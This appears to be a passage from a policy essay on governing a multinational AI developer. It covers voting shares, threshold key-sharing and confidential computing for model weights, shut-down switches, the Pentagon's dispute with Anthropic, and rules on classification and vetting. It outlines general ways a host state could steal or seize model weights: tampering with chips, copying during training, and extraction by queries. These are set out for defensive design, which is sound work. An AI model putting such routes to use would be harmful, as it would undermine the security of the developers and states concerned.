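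If all the equity counted, a major decision would need two-thirds of the 100 votes, or 66.7, which is 14.7 more than the United States has. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so to pass a major decision with founders' votes only, the United States would need almost all of those votes. If the 15 were split equally, it would need all eight founders.

Companies' shares could let the United States make every major decision alone. If companies buy the whole 23% and the project leaves those shares out of the count because they carry no vote, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%.

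It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries a vote. Much of it would go to countries that have not joined, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If that 10% doesn't vote either, the American share rises further:

| Which equity votes | Total votes | American share | Can the United States decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | No |
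| Countries buy 5 points of the 23, companies buy 18 | 82 | 63.4% | No |
| Companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies buy all 23 points, and the 10% has no vote | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States can decide alone as long as no more than 78 votes are cast, because its 52 votes are two-thirds of 78. To prevent that, countries need to buy slightly more than one of the 23 points if the 10% votes, and more than 11 if it doesn't.

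The timing of the share sales may matter more than the final shares. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares carry no votes, there would be at most 77 votes on the first day. The United States could then decide alone during the early years, when the project would be choosing a company to build the models and writing most of its rules. Under the draft treaty, it could even make amendments alone.

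The founders' vote in the main text would close this gap. A two-thirds majority of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five others. The other four Five Eyes countries would supply four of those votes, and any one of the remaining founders would supply the fifth. Those remaining founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a decision only if all four voted against it or a Five Eyes country joined them.

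Without the founders' vote, the United States could also make a deal with outsiders to overrule the smaller founders. If the 10% share carries voting rights and countries buy the whole 23%, voters outside the founding group would hold 33 votes. The United States could get the 14.7 extra votes it needs from them and release a model even if all eight other founders objected.

MacAskill meant the draft treaty to spell out his proposal in more detail, so the missing rule is probably an oversight. The oversight is instructive because the text would look balanced to a negotiator who read "two-thirds" and saw that the United States had 52%.

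None of these rules would let the other members overrule the United States, which could block any major decision with its 52%. In the draft treaty, major decisions include enforcing the project's own agreements, so if the United States broke the limit on outside training, the others could not vote to enforce it without American agreement.

### What Intelsat did differently

Intelsat's founders avoided the problem with simpler wording. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic, and its vote could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could not supply those extra votes itself, however large its share became.

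This protection was weaker on some questions, including budgets, contracts and launches, where the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then go ahead with their votes and without Europe's. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

America's allies accepted these terms in 1964 partly because the agreement was temporary and the United States had promised to renegotiate it. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Comsat, the American company that managed the satellites, had lost that role by 1979.

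MacAskill copies Intelsat's temporary arrangement. His treaty would last until five years after the project built AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. The allies might have less bargaining power when it expired than they had in the 1969 Intelsat talks. Intelsat needed ground stations all over the world, and a satellite did not make its owner less dependent on other countries. A government with AGI in data centres on its own territory might need its partners much less. The smaller founders would therefore be wise to settle the permanent voting rules at the start, or at least to agree then on a cap that would later apply to the American share.

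Intelsat also shared more knowledge than MacAskill's plan would, giving its members free access to all its inventions, technical data and information. Under MacAskill's plan, members get profits, influence and the right to buy advanced chips, but the project keeps the intellectual property. Withholding it is easier to defend for AI than for satellites, because a member with technical access to a model could quickly make many copies of it. An allied government could therefore pay for the work and learn little about how the models were made.

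### Why MacAskill accepts American predominance

MacAskill thinks a plan without an American majority would be politically unrealistic. The United States is the dominant country in AI, and he expects it to dominate in the most likely alternatives too, whether the US government runs the work or leaves it to American companies. He argues that a project that gives allies real influence over the most important decisions would be better than those alternatives. An American majority on routine matters would also speed up decisions.

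MacAskill suggests that the allies form a coalition before talks begin rather than rely on votes alone, and he lists threats they could make, such as refusing to sell the machines needed to make advanced chips. The Netherlands is the clearest case. It might have only 1% or 2% of the votes, but the United States would have great difficulty replacing the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch would have the most influence before they signed, because their power would shrink if the project secured long-term supply commitments, which MacAskill lists among the benefits for the United States.

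His argument is strongest if American companies are far ahead and likely to stay there. It is weaker on secrecy, because most security decisions would need only a simple majority. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a safety policy, which might set some security standards. But neither list of major decisions covers who vets the staff, who classifies a test result or who may see it, so on a plain reading the United States could decide all three alone.

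MacAskill includes the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Adopting those arrangements would let the project start work sooner, but four of its nine founding countries would be outsiders to its security system. The contractor would probably be American, and half the computers would be in the United States. An order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, could cut much of the staff off from those computers overnight. To guard against an American takeover, MacAskill proposes switches that let the leaders of each founding country shut down the data centres, and encrypted weights divided among the founders. These safeguards would not give the allies a say in everyday vetting or classification.

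MacAskill also acknowledges that involving more actors could make information security harder. A project with nine founders would give spies nine governments to target, compared with one for a national project, and the government with the weakest security may not be the smallest.

### Other ways to divide ownership

A blueprint published in November 2025 avoids an American majority by excluding both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", technically capable countries that would struggle to build frontier AI alone but might manage it together. No member would start with half the votes, though some would have much stronger security services than others. The coalition would also depend on outside suppliers for advanced chips, and they could attach conditions, as the United States planned to do when it offered uranium to Euratom.

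Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, has argued for a version closer to the original CERN. Many countries and companies would pool resources in shared infrastructure and run it transparently for civilian purposes. This would reassure outsiders more than a military project would, but a dangerous model would still be unsafe to publish, so the laboratory would need a guarded area and somebody to run it.

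*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single, highly secure international institution that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such development everywhere else. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to such a ban. A single facility is easier to guard than several, but its host state would have every advanced model on its territory, and the other members would have no backup if the host seized the facility.

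A ban on rivals could also make secrets last longer. Open-weight models now match the best closed ones on cyber capabilities within about four to seven months, because many developers work on the same problems. If MAGIC's ban or MacAskill's limit on training held, nobody could lawfully catch up, and a hazardous capability might stay exclusive for years. Thieves would then have more to gain, and the project would need a lasting secrecy system like NATO's. A European laboratory with many competitors could let most of its secrets expire.

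In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that, instead of a jointly owned laboratory, private companies develop AGI under government rules while investors worldwide buy their shares. He considers this more practical than a new Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. Foreign investors would share the profits without learning the companies' secrets, much as the Treaty of Cardiff let France own half of a centrifuge maker without learning its designs. Each company and its home government would stay in charge of security. If a company received an order like the one in June, its foreign shareholders would keep their shares but could still lose the use of its models.

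### What Europe has agreed so far

Of these ideas, EFAI has come closest to being realized. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it. It may have grown out of an earlier plan for a "European Frontier AI initiative", which France, Germany and the European Commission were promoting. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that the earlier project was due to launch in late March. If EFAI is the same project, it launched about eight months late and under a less ambitious name.

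The founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets three or more EU states run a shared digital project. The European Commission grants an EDIC legal personality by decision. Like the joint undertaking that Petropoulos and colleagues prefer, an EDIC is created under EU law. It would not automatically have the immunities that protect CERN's buildings and archives from its host states. The Commission has promised to speed up approval, but the consortium has not yet been set up, so the founders can still negotiate its rules.

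The companies have promised most of the cash. According to the Élysée, private partners have committed €800 million over five years, out of a total of more than €1 billion. These partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip designer. The member states also plan to give EFAI 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. This equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. However, Paperjam's *IA* reports that each state's exact commitment has not yet been settled.

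These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier laboratory. The private money comes to €160 million a year, and the public computing would add another €200 million if an hour on a chip were worth €2. The total would be less than 4% of the yearly budget that Petropoulos and colleagues consider necessary. Commenting on the earlier initiative, the Centre for Future Generations cited Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training would require billion-dollar budgets from 2027.

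EFAI may not need to compete on those terms. Its founders want it to look beyond large language models and pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. They also want it to start new companies and keep talented researchers in Europe. A laboratory that explores new methods on a modest budget will probably have few dangerous models at first, so promising open science is less risky than it would be for a company with a frontier model. The risk would grow if one of the new methods worked, especially if it made powerful models cheap to train, because others could easily copy it from a paper.

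Several important questions seem to be open:

- **Votes.** MacAskill's plan gives companies no vote. If EFAI gave them votes in proportion to the cash they put in, they could outvote the governments.
- **Scientific advice.** EFAI has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish AI research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Its power over publication is unclear.
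- **Location.** The computing would come from the members' own centres. A model trained in Finland and tested in Italy would have two host states, each with its own police and secrecy laws.
- **Security.** There seem to be no public rules on vetting, on protecting model weights or on what happens if a project produces a hazardous capability.

Telecompaper describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers, yet one of its founding partners, AMD, is an American chip designer. This is a practical choice, since Europe makes no comparable chips, and nothing suggests that AMD wants control. But AMD must obey American export law. If the founders want EFAI's work to continue through a dispute with Washington, they should find out before buying the equipment which repairs, software updates and spare parts would need American permission.

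The security rules would be easiest to write before the laboratory opens. No government yet has a dangerous model on its territory or a national company that would profit from keeping one secret, so the founders can discuss exceptions to open science without knowing whom those exceptions would favour.

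## Can divided keys and data centres stop one member from taking the model?

Agreed rules would give the other members little protection if a government with the model on its territory decided to take the weights. MacAskill's plan is meant to make that physically difficult with a divided key, shut-down switches and data centres in several countries. In the version Forethought published, nobody could read the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A footnoted version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, the standard method of dividing a key so that a set number of holders must combine their shares to use it.

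### How threshold key-sharing works

Extra copies of a key protect against loss but make theft easier. Threshold key-sharing splits the key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it but fewer cannot. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine founders with the same rule of six would need 126 locks, and each founder would carry 56 keys.

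Shamir replaced the locks with algebra. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k−1:

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The secret is a₀, the value of the curve at x = 0. Whoever divides the secret picks the other coefficients at random, then gives q(1) to the first holder, q(2) to the second, and so on.

Suppose five states want any three of them to be able to open a safe whose combination is 5. Since k is 3, the curve is a parabola. If the random coefficients are 3 and 2, then q(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², and the states receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Suppose the states holding 10, 19 and 32 pool their values, which rise by 9 and then by 13. On a parabola the rise changes by the same amount at every step, here 4, so the rise from q(0) to q(1) must be 5. The combination is therefore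 q(0) = 10 − 5 = 5.

The states holding 10 and 19 cannot do this without a third, because many parabolas pass through two points. With whole numbers, they could still work out that the combination is odd. Shamir's method removes that clue by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of holders. With the prime 11, the five pieces become 10, 8, 10, 5 and 4. Any two of them fit every possible combination from 0 to 10 equally well, so two states learn nothing about the combination from their pieces. A real key is a far longer number, but the procedure is the same.

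The holders can also replace their pieces without changing the key, by drawing a new curve with the same value at zero. Old and new pieces don't work together, so this can cut off a departing member if enough of the other members destroy their old pieces. If nine founders hold one piece each and any six pieces rebuild the key, at least four founders must actually destroy their old pieces. Otherwise, enough old pieces will remain to rebuild the key.

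A high k makes collusion harder, but it also makes blocking easier, because any n − k + 1 holders can prevent use by refusing to supply their pieces. A piece lost in a fire has the same effect as a refusal.

| Pieces needed, out of nine | Fewest founders that can block | Extra founders the Five Eyes countries need to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |

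### Six of nine founders

MacAskill's two-thirds rule would require six of the nine founders to unlock the weights, the same number as in his founders' vote. The Five Eyes countries would again need one more state, and the other four founders could again block them only if all four refused. But the United States would hold only one of the nine pieces of the key, so it could not unlock the weights alone, and the other eight could unlock them without it even if two of them refused.

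The keys would not enforce the votes. Under the voting rules the United States can veto the release of a model, but the other founders could decrypt it anyway. This would not matter if all the holders obeyed the treaty, but the main reason to divide the key is that some might not.

The arithmetic also depends on the holders being independent, which is doubtful for close intelligence partners. The Five Eyes countries don't always act together (Canada and New Zealand stayed out of the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003), but a thief wouldn't need them to agree. If the five stored their pieces on common equipment, as NATO members have done with their ciphers, one flaw could expose all five pieces. It would be prudent to treat the Five Eyes as close to a single holder of five pieces, which would need only one other holder to reach the required six.

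Founders could fix this by splitting the key into two parts and requiring both. They would divide one part among the Five Eyes and the other among the remaining four founders, and require three pieces from each group. The Five Eyes would then need three outside partners instead of one, but any two of the four outsiders could block use of the key.

Negotiators should also watch how many pieces each state gets. Shamir's method allows senior holders to have several, and the United States might reasonably ask for more than New Zealand. If the United States had five pieces and the other eight founders had one each, a two-thirds rule would require nine of the thirteen. The other eight could no longer unlock anything without the United States, and the Five Eyes, with nine pieces between them, could unlock everything by themselves.

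Shamir's scheme also needs someone to divide the key, and that person has the whole key and could keep a copy. Later methods let the holders check that their pieces are consistent, or create the key together so that nobody ever has all of it. A treaty should require one of these methods, since otherwise the members would have to trust whoever divided the key.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

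Splitting the key protects the weights while they are stored, but a chip running the model normally holds them decrypted in its memory. Once six founders had unlocked the model, a technician in the data centre could copy it. Some newer cryptographic systems let the holders use a key without assembling it, but the decryption still produces readable weights.

The main remedy is confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system. Cloud companies can use it to run a customer's model without being able to read the model, and a host state's data centre would be in a similar position.

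Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer a version of this for AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor encrypts its memory with keys that the data centre's operating system never has. The protection extends to the graphics chips, which do most of the computing, and to the links between them. Before anyone entrusts data to the system, the chips must provide signed reports of what they are and what they are running, a process called attestation. The graphics chips release the session keys only if the reports pass verification.

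A joint AI developer could combine attestation with a divided key:

1. A data centre starts a group of chips, which send their signed reports to all nine founders.
2. Each founder's computer compares the reports with a list of software that the members have approved.
3. If they match, the founder sends its piece of the key, encrypted so that only those chips can read it.
4. Once six pieces arrive, the chips rebuild the key inside the protected area and load the weights.

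Nobody in the data centre would need to see the key or the weights, and the founders would have to consent again whenever the machines restarted.

The technology is usable in 2026, but it isn't mature enough to rely on alone. In April, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still described most confidential computing as confined to central processors, and cited measurements in which graphics chips were on average 12 times faster. It also cited a 2025 finding that data travelled unencrypted between the two kinds of chip. The August paper describes encrypted links, so buyers of the right hardware no longer have that problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still treats confidential computing as work that laboratories and governments need to do. It says a production system must protect prompts, weights and answers from end to end, and limit the channels through which data can leave.

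Limiting those channels is a simple measure with a large effect. If the weights take up two terabytes and the building's outgoing link carries one megabyte a second, sending them out would take about 23 days, which gives a monitor a good chance of noticing. A slow link does not stop someone who can physically remove the disks.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. AI Frontiers lists tampering with hardware before delivery, and measuring power use and electromagnetic emissions to reveal what is inside a facility. A host government could attempt both, with its own specialists and as much time in the building as it wanted. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, which chip encryption would not prevent.

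A model is easier to take during training than when it is finished and running. The weights keep changing for weeks or months, and engineers have to inspect them when something goes wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that organizations can use confidential computing for training too, but a joint developer would have to give some people access to the protected system or let them change its software. Those people could take the model before it was finished and locked.

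Attestation also requires the members to trust signatures from the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. If the US government forced a manufacturer to sign a false report, the other founders' computers would send their pieces of the key to a machine that was copying the weights. There is no evidence that this has happened, and discovery would badly damage the manufacturer's foreign sales, but the members would still depend on American companies for a check meant to restrain the United States.

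### Data centres in several states

If the United States seized the half of the project's computing power on its territory, its partners could keep running the model elsewhere at half the previous scale. They would keep their engineers and records, and could continue developing the model. The remaining data centres might not be equally useful to all the partners, because those data centres have host states too.

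Spreading the computers across several countries protects the members' use of the model better than it protects the secrecy of the weights. Every site that runs the whole model needs all the weights, so a host that defeats the chips' protection gets the complete model. A second site also gives a thief another place to try. In principle, the developer could keep different parts of the model in different countries and pass each calculation between them, so that no site held everything. The calculation for every word of an answer would then have to cross borders, which would make the model slower and let any one host stop it.

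Shut-down switches are meant to deal with a host that seizes a site. The simplest kind sends a stop signal, which fails if the host cuts the cable first. In a better design, the chips would stop unless they received fresh approval from enough founders every day, so cutting the cable would stop the model too. This design works only as long as the host cannot alter the chips or the software that enforces the deadline, and the design cannot delete a copy that somebody has already made.

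If any founder could stop the model alone, one angry government, or a hacker who had stolen its credentials, could turn off a service that hospitals in nine countries relied on. Letting any founder impose a one-day pause, but requiring three to extend it, would limit the damage and still give the others time to react to a seizure.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's longer version describes a milder alternative, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A host that broke the agreement would lose its partners' chips but keep its own, which might be enough to run a stolen model. The partners could therefore mainly threaten to slow the host's next round of training.

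### What a host government can do without storming the building

A government can control a developer on its soil without sending in the police. It can give orders to the developer's staff and contractors, who are mostly subject to its laws. It can restrict exports, as the American order of June 2026 did when it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. It can also direct supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the US Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. Read literally, the act might let a president give one project most of the available chips, though lawyers dispute whether that would work in practice.

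Countries depend on each other for chips, since American chips need Dutch machines and Asian factories. But if the Dutch refused to sell machines, this would mainly reduce future production, whereas the United States could immediately stop deliveries and software support to a foreign data centre. The United States would therefore have the stronger position in a dispute lasting weeks.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

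A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how much pressure a government can apply to a developer without taking its model weights. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

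On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws.

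The courts disagreed about the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one law, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to order the contractor boycott. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

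The majority also held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, quotes the ruling as depending on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

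The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the designation has remained in force in the meantime. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

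The government did not seize Claude or close Anthropic, and it kept talking to the company about its newer Mythos model. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A joint AI developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would lose much less from a designation alone. An order like Hegseth's to contractors would be far more dangerous, because many chip suppliers and data centre operators also sell to the American military. Lin's ruling offers some protection against such an order, at least under the law she considered.

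The court record also shows that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model it had delivered, although the Pentagon's justification relied partly on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. If a joint developer gave one member a full copy to run on that member's own systems, the other members would be in the same position as Anthropic.

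Shut-down switches would solve that problem, but they would also let foreign governments turn off the joint model, a power the Pentagon wrongly attributed to Anthropic. If the appeals ruling stands, the United States could probably exclude such a model from its military systems even if its partners had good motives. That would give American negotiators a legal argument, as well as a political one, for refusing the switches.

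### What immunity would add

MacAskill's plan does not include immunity for the data centres. If a treaty gave them protection like CERN's, seizing them would openly breach an agreement with several allies, and the guards and officials involved would know it.

Immunity for the organization's premises is worth having, but it would not cover some of the methods a member would be most likely to use. It does not automatically extend to a contractor's premises, and MacAskill wants private companies to do the development. It also does not oblige a government to buy the model, license chip exports or let a supplier keep working with the developer. Founders would need separate promises on exports, staff and suppliers. They would also need a narrower national security exception than the one in CERN's protocol.

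### Which seizures the measures would stop

The table assumes that the developer uses all these measures and has set them up correctly.

| What a member might do | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted weights from storage | Prevented, unless it obtains enough pieces of the key |
| Use its position as operator to read the weights from running chips | Largely prevented by sound hardware |
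| Seize a data centre openly | Revealed at once; the model stops and the host is delayed while it attacks the chips |
| Tamper with the chips before they are installed | Perhaps revealed by inspection; otherwise not prevented |
| Order engineers to copy the model during training | Not prevented; revealed only if other members receive the access records |
| Cut foreign staff and users off from its own sites | Not prevented; other sites keep the service running |
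| Stop the supply of new chips | Not prevented; existing chips keep working for a time |

Nobody knows how long a host would need to extract weights from seized chips, and a well-equipped government might have practised on identical chips beforehand. Even a few weeks would give the other members time to protest, warn the operators of vulnerable systems and cut off their own supplies. Quiet theft during training is more worrying, because it needs only a few cooperative engineers and gives nobody a reason to press the switch. A member state's best protection against such theft is probably to have its own people on the training team.

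## Who should decide what is secret, and who can check the decision?

An engineer who sees a colleague copying a half-trained model for his government needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to act. Encryption and divided keys cannot create this reporting channel, so the founders have to establish it in the charter, through rules on who classifies information, who clears staff and who may read the files.

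### Who should classify information

Under Euratom, a request from one member state is enough to set a document's secrecy grade. This protects states with unusual interests, but it also lets a state hide a finding for reasons nobody can test. At a joint AI developer, the officers could decide instead, as the European Commission's officials do for the papers they write. They would be quick and would understand the model, but they might use secrecy to cover up their own mistakes. A board of member states voting by majority would be slower but harder for one government to control.

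The best-tested board of this kind is the US Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. Senior officials from several departments vote on appeals from people whose declassification requests an agency has refused. In most cases, the panel has released at least part of what the agency wanted to withhold. In 2003 President Bush let the director of central intelligence block the release of intelligence secrets unless the President overruled him. President Obama removed that power in 2009. The panel has an easier task than an international board would, because all its members work for one government.

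Majority voting is also better than a single request at separating dangerous findings from harmless ones. Suppose that each of nine governments has a 10% chance of wanting to hide a harmless finding and an 80% chance of wanting to hide a dangerous one, and that they decide independently:

| Rule | Chance that a harmless finding stays secret | Chance that a dangerous finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
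| One request is enough | 61% | Almost 100% |
| Five of nine must agree | 0.1% | 98% |
| All nine must agree | Almost zero | 13% |

Real governments talk to each other, so the figures are only illustrative. The majority rule would do worse if several governments shared the same mistaken fear.

Each member should have one vote on the board, however much it paid. If votes were proportional to investment, as in MacAskill's plan, the United States alone would have a simple majority. Serving intelligence officers could brief the board but should not sit on it or prepare its papers. In the United States, a government board decides whether to tell software makers about flaws that officials have found. Its 2017 charter makes the NSA its secretariat, even though the NSA exploits such flaws.

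If the board decided by majority, it could release a finding that one state considered dangerous. Estonia, for example, might believe that a finding endangered its power grid but fail to persuade four other members to withhold it. The charter could let any member delay a release once, for 30 days. Estonia could use the time to protect the grid or argue its case, but it could not prevent the release on its own.

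### Publication by default

The charter also has to settle what happens when the board cannot agree or never gets round to voting. Under Euratom's rule, a graded finding then stays secret. Under publication by default, it comes out:

1. Every finding becomes public on a set date unless the board votes to withhold it.
2. A vote to withhold needs written reasons that name the harm, and an end date.
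3. Renewal needs new reasons and a larger majority, such as six of nine.
4. If the end date passes without a vote, the developer releases the finding.

Records that would help someone make a biological weapon and the weights of the newest models need an exception. They could stay secret without an end date, but the board should still review them every year.

Under Obama's 2009 order, American officials who classify information must choose a date or event for its release. If they cannot identify a date or event within ten years, the usual limit is ten years. That is far too long for most of an AI developer's secrets, but the method would work with shorter periods.

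The EU's Court of Justice has supported the demand for reasons. In 2007 it ruled on a case in which Germany objected to the release of documents it had sent to the Commission about an industrial project on a protected nature site in Hamburg. The court held that a member state can block the release of such documents only on the basis of one of the exceptions in the EU's access law. The ruling does not help with documents graded Confidential or above in defence and similar fields, because the same law allows their release only with the originator's consent.

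The board could save time by agreeing in advance which categories of information to keep secret. The Council of the European Atomic Energy Community told the Commission to list the kinds of information that should have a security grading, and to revise the list periodically with the national authorities. An AI developer's list could classify test scores as normally public and working attacks as normally secret.

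If secrecy expires automatically, a busy board might miss a deadline and let something dangerous out. Staff should therefore warn the board a month before each deadline, and the Director-General could postpone a release once, for two weeks.

### One discovery under both rules

Suppose a joint AI developer with nine member countries trains a model that finds 300 exploitable flaws in a web-server program used by hospitals, banks and armies in all nine.

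| Time | Publication by default | Euratom's highest-grading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Security officers impose a 14-day hold and report the flaws to the program's maker | Officials grade the finding provisionally and send it to nine governments |
| By day 14 | The board announces that the model has reached a dangerous level, and sets end dates for secrecy about the flaws and the test transcripts | Governments study the list of flaws |
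| Month 3 | The maker has repaired most of the flaws, and the developer publishes details once users have had time to update | Eight governments ask for release and one asks for Top Secret, so Top Secret applies |
| Months 4–7 | The board decides whether the transcripts still need protection, as open-weight models begin to find similar flaws | The finding stays secret, although outsiders with open-weight models can rediscover the flaws |
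| After that | The weights become eligible for release once a downloadable model matches all their hazardous capabilities | Release needs all nine governments to agree |

Under the highest-grading rule, nine governments would have the list before the maker did. A European maker might get a confidential warning through its own government, but Euratom's rules provide no such route for a maker in California.

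A repair could be difficult even then, because Euratom's secrecy gradings also apply to any document based on a graded one. Read literally, that rule would cover the programmers' notes on how to fix the flaws, and perhaps the published code for the repair.

The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used one such flaw, in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years before warning the company. Microsoft released a fix that March, but by then someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which had not installed the fix.

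Publication by default would have a drawback here too. If one member's army ran the program on equipment that would take a year to update, the published details would help its enemies for most of that year, even with a 30-day delay. The army could switch off the equipment or isolate it from outside networks, but its government would have good reason to resent the rule.

### Who clears the staff

A treaty organization that relies on national vetting gets access to police and intelligence files it could not collect itself. It also lets each government remove its own nationals. Van Achter, a Belgian lawyer, explains that NATO must end an employee's appointment if the employee's country withdraws or does not renew their clearance. In January 2014, NATO's Appeals Board ruled that such a dismissal remained lawful even though the country later restored the clearance, because only the employee's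 clearance status on the day of dismissal counted. The employee could apply to return, but NATO did not have to reverse the dismissal.

A government can even remove someone from classified work if its national authority doesn't reply when the person's clearance is due for renewal. The European Commission may extend the old authorization for up to 12 months, but if there is still no reply, it must move the person to work that needs no clearance.

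National vetting can also fail by clearing someone who should have been refused. Until 2006, Herman Simm ran the Estonian office that protected NATO secrets, so other Estonians' access depended partly on his judgement. He was working for Russia at the time, and in 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison.

The developer could vet people itself, with its own investigators and interviews. It would be freer of national pressure but would know less, because no government would open its intelligence files to a foreign investigator. It would be better for national authorities to advise and the developer to decide, with a right of appeal.

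Some countries already give their nationals a serious appeal over security clearances. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 14-05067* (2015), an American scientist at NATO could have lost his clearance over a series of security lapses, such as leaving a safe open and restricted papers in an unlocked drawer. The Department of Defense had to give him written reasons. He had a lawyer and called three witnesses, including NATO's security manager, who did not consider him a security risk. The judge granted the clearance. The same office also cleared another NATO employee, partly because his last lapse was more than three years old.

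The scientist's case took two and a half years from application to decision. He kept working with classified material in the meantime, but an AI engineer suspended for that long would miss several generations of models. The judge also belonged to the department that had raised the concerns, and American law requires such judges to refuse a clearance if they are in doubt.

Belgium has an outside appeal body. According to comiteri.be's *What decisions can the Appeal Body take*, the body can order the authorities to grant a clearance, or to investigate further and decide again by a deadline. It must give reasons for its decisions, but it may withhold from the applicant any whose disclosure would harm national interests or expose a source. Nobody can appeal against its decisions.

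These are national remedies, so an engineer's rights would depend on her nationality. To offer everyone the same appeal, a joint AI developer would have to set up its own tribunal or use an existing international one.

### What international tribunals have done

The leading case concerns loyalty checks rather than security clearances. In January 1953 a presidential order set up checks on Americans who worked for the United Nations and related bodies. Peter Duberg, who worked for UNESCO, did not answer two questionnaires and in July 1954 refused, on grounds of conscience, to appear before the loyalty board at the American embassy in Paris. UNESCO's director-general decided that his conduct fell short of the "high standards of integrity" the job required and did not renew his contract. The internal appeals board wanted the director-general to reverse the decision, but he refused.

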